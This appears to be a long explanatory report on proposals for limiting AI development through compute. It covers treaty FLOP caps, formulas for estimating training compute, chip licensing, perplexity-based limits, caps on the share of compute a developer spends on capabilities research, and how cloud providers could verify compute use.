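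In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a cap a thousand times higher, 10^27 FLOP, and a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which a system runs. That speed is roughly the combined peak of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. At that speed, a cluster would take about 116 days to perform 10^27 operations.

Aguirre counts all the computation that could have affected a model's output. This includes data preparation, training, fine-tuning and the training of any larger model whose answers the developer used as training data. The count excludes discarded trial models, so a developer could use several times the cap on experiments that lead to one model. An international agency could raise or lower the cap in discussion with its members. Large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing, and the governor could stop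 them by withholding it.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress toward superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training, which is further training of a model that has already learned from its main dataset. Developers would need advance approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and would be monitored. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, the application would include all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same numbers.

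A technical body could change these thresholds, but the United States and China would each have a veto. The draft leaves room for exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. People could keep using models that already exceed the cap, which the 2023 treaty would not allow. If a developer exceeded the limits without authorisation, the coalition would assume it was trying to build superintelligence. Countries could respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, then with stronger measures to disrupt the project.

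*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on enforcement. Its proposed "Compute Pause Button" would combine limits built into chips, a registry of who owns them, and controls on their production and export. The paper mentions 10^25 FLOP as a commonly cited starting point but leaves the number to a governing body.

| Proposal | Cap | What counts | Who can relax it | What happens at the limit |
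|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 treaty | 10^24 FLOP | Compute needed to develop a system | Member states, later an agency | States ban development, possession and use |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s | All computation behind an output, and the speed of running | An international agency with its members | Chips get no further permission |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | Training that changes a model's parameters | A technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes | The run is illegal and countries may intervene |
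| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not fixed | Training compute, as recorded by chips | The licensing authority | Chips stop or slow down |

The caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP partly because their aims differ. Aguirre's cap is a backstop against runaway superintelligence, with liability and licensing rules for weaker systems. MIRI wants new models to stay below today's frontier. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, and that DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, took about four times as much compute.

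Some proposals make an exception for one institution. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Bilge under which only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, up to a limit of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Estimating the FLOP of a training run

Before a run starts, a developer can estimate its size from the design of the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

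Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Some models use only part of their network for each token, so only the parameters in that part count.

A different formula works from the hardware, so an inspector can apply it during the run:

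training FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is always below 1 because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training would take 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This is six times MIRI's cap, but below the EU's reporting threshold and less than 1% of Aguirre's cap. To comply with MIRI's cap, the developer could train the same model on at most about 1.7 trillion tokens.

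If the developer has 10,000 H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, and runs them at 40% utilisation, the full run will take about 17.6 days. It will cross the cap of 10^24 FLOP late on the third day, so an inspector who visited once a week would arrive too late to stop it there.

The two formulas can also be checked against each other. After ten days, the cluster should have done about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and processed 5.7 trillion tokens. If the developer reports only 3 trillion, either the chips ran at about 21% utilisation or some of them were doing other work. An honest developer's utilisation varies too, so a small discrepancy wouldn't prove anything.

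MIRI uses the hardware formula to choose which clusters need monitoring. Its draft would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored because they would need 730 days at full peak speed to reach 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the run would take five years. But the same 16 chips could reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days at full speed, or about six months at 40%. The cluster rule is therefore much better at preventing illegal training from scratch than illegal post-training.

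The formulas don't specify what counts as one FLOP. Chips can do arithmetic on 32-, 16- or 8-bit numbers, and arithmetic on shorter numbers is faster but less precise. The 2023 treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations but has no rule for converting operations in the shorter formats that developers now commonly use. MIRI's draft counts the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the actual number of operations, so a developer can't lower its total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

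Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities like these give developers loopholes. For example, if a rule counted only the final run, a developer could split one project into several runs or move work into preparing data. Aguirre's definition closes these loopholes fairly well, but an auditor would need records of every model and dataset that contributed to the result.

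### Chips that need permission to keep working

A cap on paper still needs someone to stop the run. Under a hardware permission scheme, the chips would do this themselves. The scheme works much like a prepaid account, with operations instead of dollars:

1. The chip starts with an allowance of zero.
2. A regulator or treaty body issues a licence for a set number of operations, signed so that nobody can forge it.
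3. The chip checks the signature and adds that number to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or becomes very slow until it receives another licence.

Al Ramiah and colleagues use the term "offline licensing" because an operator can deliver the licence on physical media to a machine with no internet connection.

The size of each licence determines how far a run can get before the authority has to approve more compute. An H100 at 40% utilisation would take 29 days to use a licence for 10^21 FLOP. But 10,000 such chips would together have licences for 10^25 FLOP, enough to finish the example run without further approval. To be able to stop that cluster at 10^24 FLOP, the authority could license each chip for at most 10^20 FLOP at a time. The operator would then need a new licence for each chip about every three days.

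Counting operations on each chip separately also doesn't show which training run they belong to, so a developer could divide a large run among many chips, each within its allowance. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) describes a more ambitious design that could limit a training run's total FLOP. It would put a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. As Al Ramiah and colleagues explain, each processor would attach a receipt to its results recording how much computation had gone into them. The next processor would add its own share, so the finished model would come with a total for the whole run. Countries could agree on the rules and update them without replacing the chips.

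Al Ramiah and colleagues estimated in September 2025 how ready these methods were:

| Method | Research still needed | Resistance to tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing through a firmware update | Within a year | Low |
| Limits on how many chips can connect | Less than a year | Medium |
| Secure processors and FLOP caps built into hardware | Several years | High |

The quickest method, updating a chip's firmware (the software built into it), is the easiest to defeat. A well-funded company or a government might alter the firmware, and Scher and colleagues add that the owner of a hidden chip could choose not to install the update. Limits on the connections between chips have also become less reliable, because researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed.

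Aguirre is more optimistic and argues that the relevant chips already have the security features needed for a first version. His claim is compatible with the table, since a first version might work well for companies that don't try to break it. A treaty between rival governments needs something stronger, which would be several years away even if work began immediately. Until then, the rivals would have to rely mostly on inspectors.

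### Why a fixed number ages

The main argument for a cap in FLOP is that a developer can calculate the total before training begins. Nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, and MIRI argues that by then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. The same reasoning supports reserving budget before each request rather than checking the bill afterwards. A FLOP cap is also difficult for a developer to exceed by accident and easy for everyone else to understand.

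It is less clear that the cap is set at the right level. MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, and calls its own thresholds a best guess. It prefers a low cap because setting it too high could do permanent damage. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it would support a cap of 10^23 about as well as one of 10^24. A low cap would also deprive people of useful models that might have been safe.

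Even a well-chosen cap would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, as researchers find better algorithms. MIRI believes the recent trend is much faster. At a threefold fall each year, after a little over four years a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would permit a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

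An obvious reply is to lower the cap over time. To keep the permitted capability constant, it would have to follow this rule:

cap after t years = starting cap ÷ 3^t

The largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink at the same rate:

| Years | Cap on training | Largest unmonitored cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 H100s |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 H100s |
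| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 of an H100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.2 of an H100 |

By the third year, inspectors would have to monitor individual chips, and within a few more years, ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case. Faster hardware adds to the problem. Aguirre concedes that a threshold in FLOP/s will cover smaller and smaller clusters as chips improve, and eventually single chips.

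Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. After another discovery of that size, a cap that falls by a factor of three each year would be too high for some time.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better algorithms as well as training. Monitored runs could use only approved methods, and governments would look for illegal research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The draft's supporters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which would make enforcement easier. But an algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre, and Scher and colleagues think restricting research is normally a bad idea. If the restrictions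 failed, better algorithms would keep making the cap less effective.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could revise the threshold regularly. The panel could lower it whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models had needed. The EU can already revise its 10^25 threshold quickly, because the Commission can change it without full parliamentary approval. However, the panel could react only to existing models, and it wouldn't learn about a way to use less compute if the developer who discovered it kept it secret.

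Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could veto a reduction in the cap. Negotiators could avoid this by writing annual reductions into the agreement from the start, so that the veto applied to departures from the schedule instead. Such a schedule would suit a pause of a year or two, but the table suggests that no schedule would be enough for a much longer pause unless algorithmic progress slowed.

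### Compute used after the main training

A cap on the main training run also does not limit capability that a developer adds later. Post-training can teach a model to reason through hard problems, and Ansari points out that extra inference can make up for less training.

MIRI sets a separate limit for post-training, and Aguirre counts fine-tuning towards the model's total compute. Inference is harder to limit because most of it is ordinary use. Scher and colleagues focus on training and accept that a shift towards inference could weaken their agreement. They think controls on inference would have to be more invasive, so countries should stop before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run.

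Aguirre's speed limit applies to inference, but at 10^20 FLOP/s it is so high that it would restrain only an enormous system. A developer that used 1,000 H100s to make repeated attempts at a problem would reach about 1% of the limit, however long it continued.

### A limit on measured performance

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different unit. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. Developers usually report its logarithm:

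log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score is better. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37%, and 0.76 to about 47%.

Pachocki reports that scores on OpenAI's own program code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further major capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they had reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the proposal, but Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date.

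This unit largely solves the problem of better algorithms in the main training phase. If a discovery lets a developer reach 0.70 with a third of the compute, the developer reaches the limit sooner, and nobody has to revise it. But the score is harder to know in advance. Developers can predict it from smaller runs, but MIRI points out that such predictions assume fixed algorithms and data. A developer would have to measure the score during training and stop in time.

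Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable either. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 bytes equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one company divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 320, the first model scores 0.80 and the second scores 0.625, so only the second appears to have passed a limit of 0.70. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes gives both models the same score, 0.20.

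Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested this correction. Microsoft also reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 using OpenAI's test data and tokenizer. This shows that two companies can compare scores directly if they share a test, although a widely shared test could leak into training data and make the scores misleadingly good. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* includes a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

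A more serious objection is that perplexity measures only the main training phase. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning, and a limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning makes a model much more capable without improving its perplexity, which is presumably one reason he wants other measurements too.

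A developer might also game the score. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it would be easy to make a model's perplexity worse while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game, but agrees that a developer could do this deliberately. Even if outsiders ran a fixed test, the developer could train the model to do badly on that kind of text.

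Stein-Perlman's other objection also applies to FLOP caps on single models. A developer that stays below the limit can keep running experiments and improving its algorithms, then advance very quickly once the limit is lifted or ignored. Under Aguirre's cap, for instance, a company could train twenty models at 9 × 10^26 FLOP each. Slowing that research would require a limit on the compute a developer devotes to it across all its projects, set either as a fixed amount or as a percentage of the developer's total compute.

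## Shares, minimums and charges as limits on developers' compute

Several proposals from 2026 would limit the share of a developer's compute use that goes to capabilities research, meaning all the work that makes the developer's AI more capable. They wouldn't limit total compute, so the developer could keep buying chips and serving customers.

### Two ways to divide a developer's compute

In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a group of AI forecasters proposed that the US government require leading developers to use at least, say, 70% of their compute for external inference (running models for outside customers) and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research.

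The inference minimum is the main limit, because chips serving customers can't train a new model. Developers would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data. Otherwise, a developer could have an outside company pose as a customer, generate training data and send it back. A minimum of 100% would stop frontier training, and AI Futures Project suggests it as a temporary pause that needs little preparation. Engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run during the pause, and a developer could generate training data before it began.

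The safety minimum relies on publication because regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, and much of the work is both. A company that used this compute for a capabilities project would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. However, researchers may avoid testing safety methods on the company's newest systems if publication would reveal how those systems work, so AI Futures Project would allow some redactions. It would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that a company misusing all of it would do little harm, and raise the figure later. In its forecasts, it assumes that safety work would still help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute used for capabilities research, which doubles the effective allocation to that research.

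Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping capabilities research directly. They define it broadly, as any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Developers would first publish audited reports of how they divide their compute, an arrangement called verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), and then shift compute to other uses. Larsen and Dean give an example:

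| Use of compute | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The columns fall slightly short of 100%, probably because of rounding.)

Most of the compute that leaves capabilities research goes to customers. Compute for other research nearly triples but is still less than half of the 25% that AI Futures Project wants for safety. A developer with 1,000 units of compute could use 190 for capabilities research in this example, but only 50 under the two minimums.

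### How long a cap might delay progress

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability when AI systems do most of the research on their successors. They call the estimate rough and are not very confident in any single detail of their proposal. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use it to adopt a more durable policy.

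Any such estimate depends on how much research slows when it loses compute, and on how far away the explosion would otherwise have been. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, uses a common growth law for the first part:

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ difficulty

Difficulty rises as researchers use up the easier improvements. Under this law, halving research effort at every stage doubles the time needed to reach a given level. But effort probably falls by less than compute does, because researchers can drop their least promising experiments first. A simple way to allow for this is to make effort proportional to compute raised to a power a, between 0 and 1. Cutting research from 64% of compute to 15% then multiplies the time needed by:

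slowdown = (64 ÷ 15)^a

The following table is an illustration and doesn't reconstruct Larsen and Dean's own calculation.

| a | Slowdown | Delay if the explosion was 6 months away | Delay if it was 12 months away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 times | 6 months | 13 months |
| 0.75 | 3.0 times | 12 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 4.3 times | 20 months | 39 months |

A one-year delay is well within this range, but so are delays of six months and three years. The table leaves out growth in the developer's total compute, which would shorten the longer delays. The LessWrong post mentions an error in the other direction. Its model assumes that a developer never has to restart training from scratch, which would take much longer with less compute.

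Forecasts of when the explosion would come without a cap are also changing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 on how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to thezvi's *AI #194*, many people then moved their forecasts earlier, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo now puts the explosion in 2027 in his baseline scenario. thezvi thinks they moved them too far. But if Kokotajlo's scenario is right, a cap that starts in January would have only months of progress left to slow down.

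The gap between American and Chinese developers gives another estimate of the delay. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that having about 16 times as much compute should give the top American developers a lead of about 13 months. If every doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, a cut from 64% to 15% would cause a delay of about seven months. This is less than Larsen and Dean's year, but it is based on a period when people still did most of the research, so it could be too low for a period when AI systems do the research and need compute to run as well as to experiment.

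### Why a share is softer than a fixed amount

A developer limited to a share of its compute can expand its research by expanding everything else. Suppose its total compute doubles every year. Research held to 15% of the total gets back to the amount it had at 64% when:

15 × 2^t = 64, so t = log₂(64 ÷ 15) ≈ 2.1 years

The table compares this with a fixed amount, for a developer that starts with 100 units of compute.

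| Years | Total compute | Research at 64% | Research at 15% | Research fixed at 15 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 64 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 200 | 128 | 30 | 15 |
| 2 | 400 | 256 | 60 | 15 |
| 3 | 800 | 512 | 120 | 15 |

The 15% column follows the same path as the 64% column, about 2.1 years later. Capabilities wouldn't necessarily be delayed by as much, because the developer keeps its existing models and algorithms and continues to improve them. The fixed amount never catches up and is less than 2% of the total by the third year.

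The recovery time depends heavily on how fast total compute grows. If research is held to 15% of compute, it recovers in 1.3 years when total compute triples each year, and in 3.6 years when total compute grows by half each year. Under AI Futures Project's 5% limit, recovery takes 3.7 years if total compute doubles each year.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a reason this difference matters. It models the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can do, measured by how long the task takes a person. In the model, when compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. A share cap reduces research compute once and then lets it grow as fast as before, so on this theory progress would eventually return to its old pace. A fixed amount would stop research compute from growing. The experimental support is modest because it comes from comparing models within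 two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

A share limit also gives the developer a reason to increase its total compute. Under a 15% cap, every 85 units it adds for customers or safety work allow another 15 units of capabilities research. A developer that valued research highly enough might serve customers at a loss to be allowed more of it. A regulator could prevent this by halving the permitted share whenever total compute doubles, which would be equivalent to capping research at a fixed amount of compute.

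Fixed limits raise a fairness problem that shares mostly avoid. If every company is limited to 150 units of compute for research, a company with 1,000 units in total has to cut back sharply, while one with 200 may not have to cut back at all. A regulator could instead base each company's limit on its past use, but this would reward the companies that had used the most compute on capabilities.

Unlike a fixed limit, a fixed minimum becomes weaker as a developer's compute grows. Twenty units reserved for safety are 20% of the developer's compute when the total is 100 units, but only 5% after the total doubles twice. OpenAI's unmet pledge of 20% for safety applied to the compute it had secured by the time of the announcement, so later growth would have reduced the pledge as a share of the total. A regulator who wants safety research to keep up with capabilities research should therefore set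 the safety minimum as a share and the capabilities limit as a fixed amount.

### Paying developers to move compute

The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants to prepare incentives for developers to move compute, without yet requiring them to do so. Under its plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would write guidelines specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a developer passed a threshold in these guidelines, the government would consider encouraging it to move compute and staff to other work, such as spreading existing AI more widely or doing research that makes further automation safer.

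IFP doesn't think the automation of AI research justifies such a step yet. It wants policies that target only serious and irreversible harms, have few downsides if the risks turn out to be small, and don't put cautious companies at a disadvantage. It thinks capabilities might still improve much faster under its version of pacing than they do today. Larsen and Dean's cap is meant to slow progress as soon as it takes effect, so the two plans differ in their aims as well as methods.

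One incentive IFP mentions is a CAISI subsidy for compute used by alignment teams, which work on making AI systems behave as intended. This would increase safety research but might not reduce capabilities research. A developer that uses 64 units for capabilities and receives ten free units for safety can use all 74. To move compute out of capabilities research, the payment would have to depend on how much capabilities compute the developer gives up. A payment of $2 for each GPU-hour given up has the same immediate effect on the developer's choice as a charge of $2 for each GPU-hour used, but taxpayers fund the payment.

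Only a government can impose a charge, whereas developers could in principle agree on shares among themselves. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that American antitrust law could treat such a deal as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. Legal exemptions give only partial protection, so even voluntary shares might need the government's involvement.

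### When a charge beats a cap

The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two kinds of limit, quantities and prices, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator who sets a quantity knows how much firms will do but not what it will cost them, while one who sets a price knows the most they will pay for each further unit but not how much they will do. Which uncertainty is worse depends on how quickly the cost and benefit of each further unit change as firms do more.

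Applied to research compute, let the regulator choose how many units a developer should cut. Each further unit costs the developer more than the one before, and c measures how fast this cost rises. Each further unit also benefits the public less than the one before, and b measures how fast this benefit falls. The regulator knows b and c but may misjudge the overall level of the developer's costs, and σ² is the variance of that error. The expected advantage of a charge over a cap is then:

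advantage of the charge = σ² × (c − b) ÷ 2c²

The charge is better when c is larger than b, and the cap is better when b is larger than c.

Suppose the regulator wants the developer to cut 40 units. Each further unit costs the developer $2 million more to cut than the last, so c is 2. The true cost of every unit is equally likely to be $20 million above or below the regulator's estimate, so σ² is 400. If a charge is set so that the developer cuts 40 units on average, it cuts 30 when its costs are high and 50 when they are low, whereas under a cap it cuts 40 in both cases.

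If b is 1, the charge is better by 400 × (2 − 1) ÷ 8, or $50 million on average. The public loses little when the developer cuts 30 units instead of 40, and the developer avoids the most expensive part of the cut. If b is 6, the cap is better by $200 million, because the public badly needs the last ten units of the cut.

The formula assumes straight-line costs and benefits over the relevant range, a single decision with no later revision, developers that minimise their costs, and perfect enforcement of both rules. It also assumes that errors about developers' costs are unrelated to errors about the danger. Uncertainty about the danger doesn't change the comparison by itself, since it affects both rules equally.

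Some harms from AI, such as disruption to jobs, grow gradually with capability. For these, b is small and a charge is attractive. If slightly more research could lead to a model that escapes human control, b is very large near that point and a cap is better. However, nobody knows where that point is. If it could be anywhere over a wide range, each unit of research adds a similar amount of expected harm, which makes b smaller and weakens the argument for a cap.

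The assumption that errors about cost and danger are unrelated probably fails for AI, which strengthens the argument for a cap. A developer gains most from extra research when its AI is about to start improving itself quickly, which is also when that research may be most dangerous. The developer would then pay the charge and carry on. In the formula, a positive correlation between the two errors reduces the charge's advantage and can make it negative even when c is larger than b.

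Nobody has good estimates of b and c. In a September forum post, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) reported seeing no great analysis of how much benefit society would lose by slowing frontier development. Weitzman's formula can therefore show what the choice depends on, but it can't yet give an answer in dollars for AI.

### Charging first and forbidding later

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends that regulators combine the two by taxing a company's research compute progressively up to a hard cap. It also recommends a separate cap on individual training runs, in case companies evade the tax and the first cap. The tax is meant for risks that rise smoothly with capability, and the caps for risks that could arise suddenly, such as misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) and catastrophic misuse.

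For example, a government could let each developer use 20 million GPU-hours a month for research for free, then charge $1 per hour for the next 20 million and $3 per hour for the 20 million after that, with a cap of 60 million. A developer that gains $2 from each extra GPU-hour would stop at 40 million and pay $20 million. One that gains $10 would use all 60 million and pay $80 million. The cap limits only the second developer, while the charges make the first decide which experiments are worth running.

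This resembles the usage credits that Anthropic sells to subscribers up to a spending limit, but a government would find it much harder to set the tax and the cap. If the tax is too low, every developer will use as much compute as the cap allows, and the tax will only raise money. A rich developer could also pay to reach the dangerous range if the cap is too high.

The essay also argues that taxes on tokens, bans on new data centres and six-month pauses in training have significant downsides if a government uses them alone. For instance, a tax on all tokens would discourage the customer use that AI Futures Project and IFP want to expand. A tax on research compute avoids this but requires auditors to separate research from other uses.

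### Conditional and unconditional limits

Larsen and Dean's 15% cap would be an unconditional limit if a government adopted it, because it would take effect in January 2027 whatever AI systems could do by then. A conditional limit depends on an event or a measurement. IFP's plan is conditional, and so is a proposal in a November 2026 LessWrong post to devote 25% of compute to safety once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

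Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed several conditions for American law the same month. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work.

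Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time.

Conditional limits preserve the benefits of AI if the danger never appears. IFP argues that they also make agreement easier, because people who doubt that AI will ever pass a threshold have little to lose by accepting the limit. The main weakness is that developers could game the tests that trigger the limit, just as they could game a perplexity score. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by training the model further on the tested tasks to see what it can really do.

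Waiting for a condition can also mean acting too late. AI Futures Project is confident that strong limits should begin around the time of the "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strong limits would be good today, but all support trying moderate ones now. They worry that a government that plans to wait may change its mind, or that AI may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees it has passed this one.

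### Slowing progress at the wrong time

AI Futures Project raises the serious objection to its own allocation proposal that a constant share gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. Extra time is worth more later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems are good enough to help with safety research.

Suppose AI would pass through four stages in 12, 6, 3 and 1 months, because each generation speeds up research on the next. If a constant share makes every stage take twice as long, it adds 22 months. Twelve of those months come in the first stage and only one in the last, when people most need time to react.

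A waiting period spreads the delay differently. If Amodei's 60 to 90 days added two to three months to each stage, the first would take about 20% longer, while the last would take three or four times as long. AI Futures Project suggests a stronger version, in which developers could use a model to help with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. It projects that progress would be faster than under the allocation minimums at low levels of capability and slower at high ones. The actual delay under either version depends on how much older models can do in the meantime.

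A regulator could also keep the share but lower it as capabilities rise. AI Futures Project recommends that the government measure frontier models regularly and adjust the minimums to match. Capabilities research might get 40% of compute at first, 15% once AI can do most software engineering and 5% after that. This answers much of the objection if regulators can change the share faster than the models improve.

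AI Futures Project would prefer that a government limit risk directly, if it could do so well. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that each company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum for that chance. A company could go faster when it had strong evidence of safety, or meet the limit by using a safer but less efficient design. If its models misbehaved, the company would have a reason to withdraw them, whereas a compute share would only slow development of its next models.

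Even so, AI Futures Project would start with the simpler limits. Risk estimates are subjective, companies would pressure the assessors for lower numbers, and a government could use harsh assessments to punish a company it disliked. A compute share applies to every company equally, and an official who ignores a violation is easier to catch. Extra time at low capability also has some value if security is poor, because rivals have less to steal.

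Competition from China restricts how long any of these limits could last if the United States acted alone. AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely. AI Futures Project would let the government relax the limits if China sped up. ChinaTalk expects limits on American compute to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it, partly because Chinese developers learn so much from American models.

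AI Futures Project gives an example risk limit of about 1% per company per month, which it admits is enormously high. It also gives 18 months as an example of how long the most dangerous period would last at full speed. Over that period, three companies at the limit would have a combined chance of about 42% of causing a catastrophe. If slower progress stretched the period to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a 60% chance. A government using such a limit would therefore also need a budget for the total risk over the whole period, and would have to lower the monthly limit as the period grew longer.

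## How providers and auditors check compute use

To enforce a limit on a developer's compute, a regulator needs figures that don't come only from the developer. Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which already keep detailed records for billing.

### What a cloud provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that a provider can work out how much compute a customer's job used, and roughly what kind of job it was, without reading the customer's code or data. The provider needs only its billing information and basic technical data about its hardware.

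| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Who is paying | Whom the customer is working for |
| Chips and hours billed | The most compute the customer could have used | How busy the chips were |
| Chip activity | How busy the chips were | What they were computing |
| Network traffic between chips | Whether many chips were working on one job | Which model and data the job involved |

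Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 20 days. The provider bills the customer for 4.8 million GPU-hours, which at the chips' peak speed is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. To pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the chips would have had to average more than about 59% of their peak speed. If the provider's activity data put the average at 40%, the job stayed below the threshold.

Identifying the kind of job, such as training or inference, is harder. A large training run tends to occupy thousands of chips for weeks, with the chips constantly exchanging data, whereas inference for the public rises and falls with demand. But much of today's training consists of letting a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, and those attempts are inference. Heim and colleagues list reliable classification among the unsolved research problems.

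They also acknowledge that a provider can't currently check what data a model trained on, or whether a developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. A provider would have the same problem telling safety research from capabilities research, since both can involve the same kind of job on the same chips. It could therefore confirm that a developer used 5 million GPU-hours in a month, but not that only 5% of them went to capabilities research. It also can't count the compute that the developer rents from other providers.

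Heim and colleagues propose four roles for providers. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would store high-level information about each customer's use. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some facts about their work, such as whether a developer had reported a training run above a legal threshold. As enforcers, they would restrict or cut off customers who broke the rules. Airlines and banks already do similar work for governments by checking identities, keeping records and turning people away.

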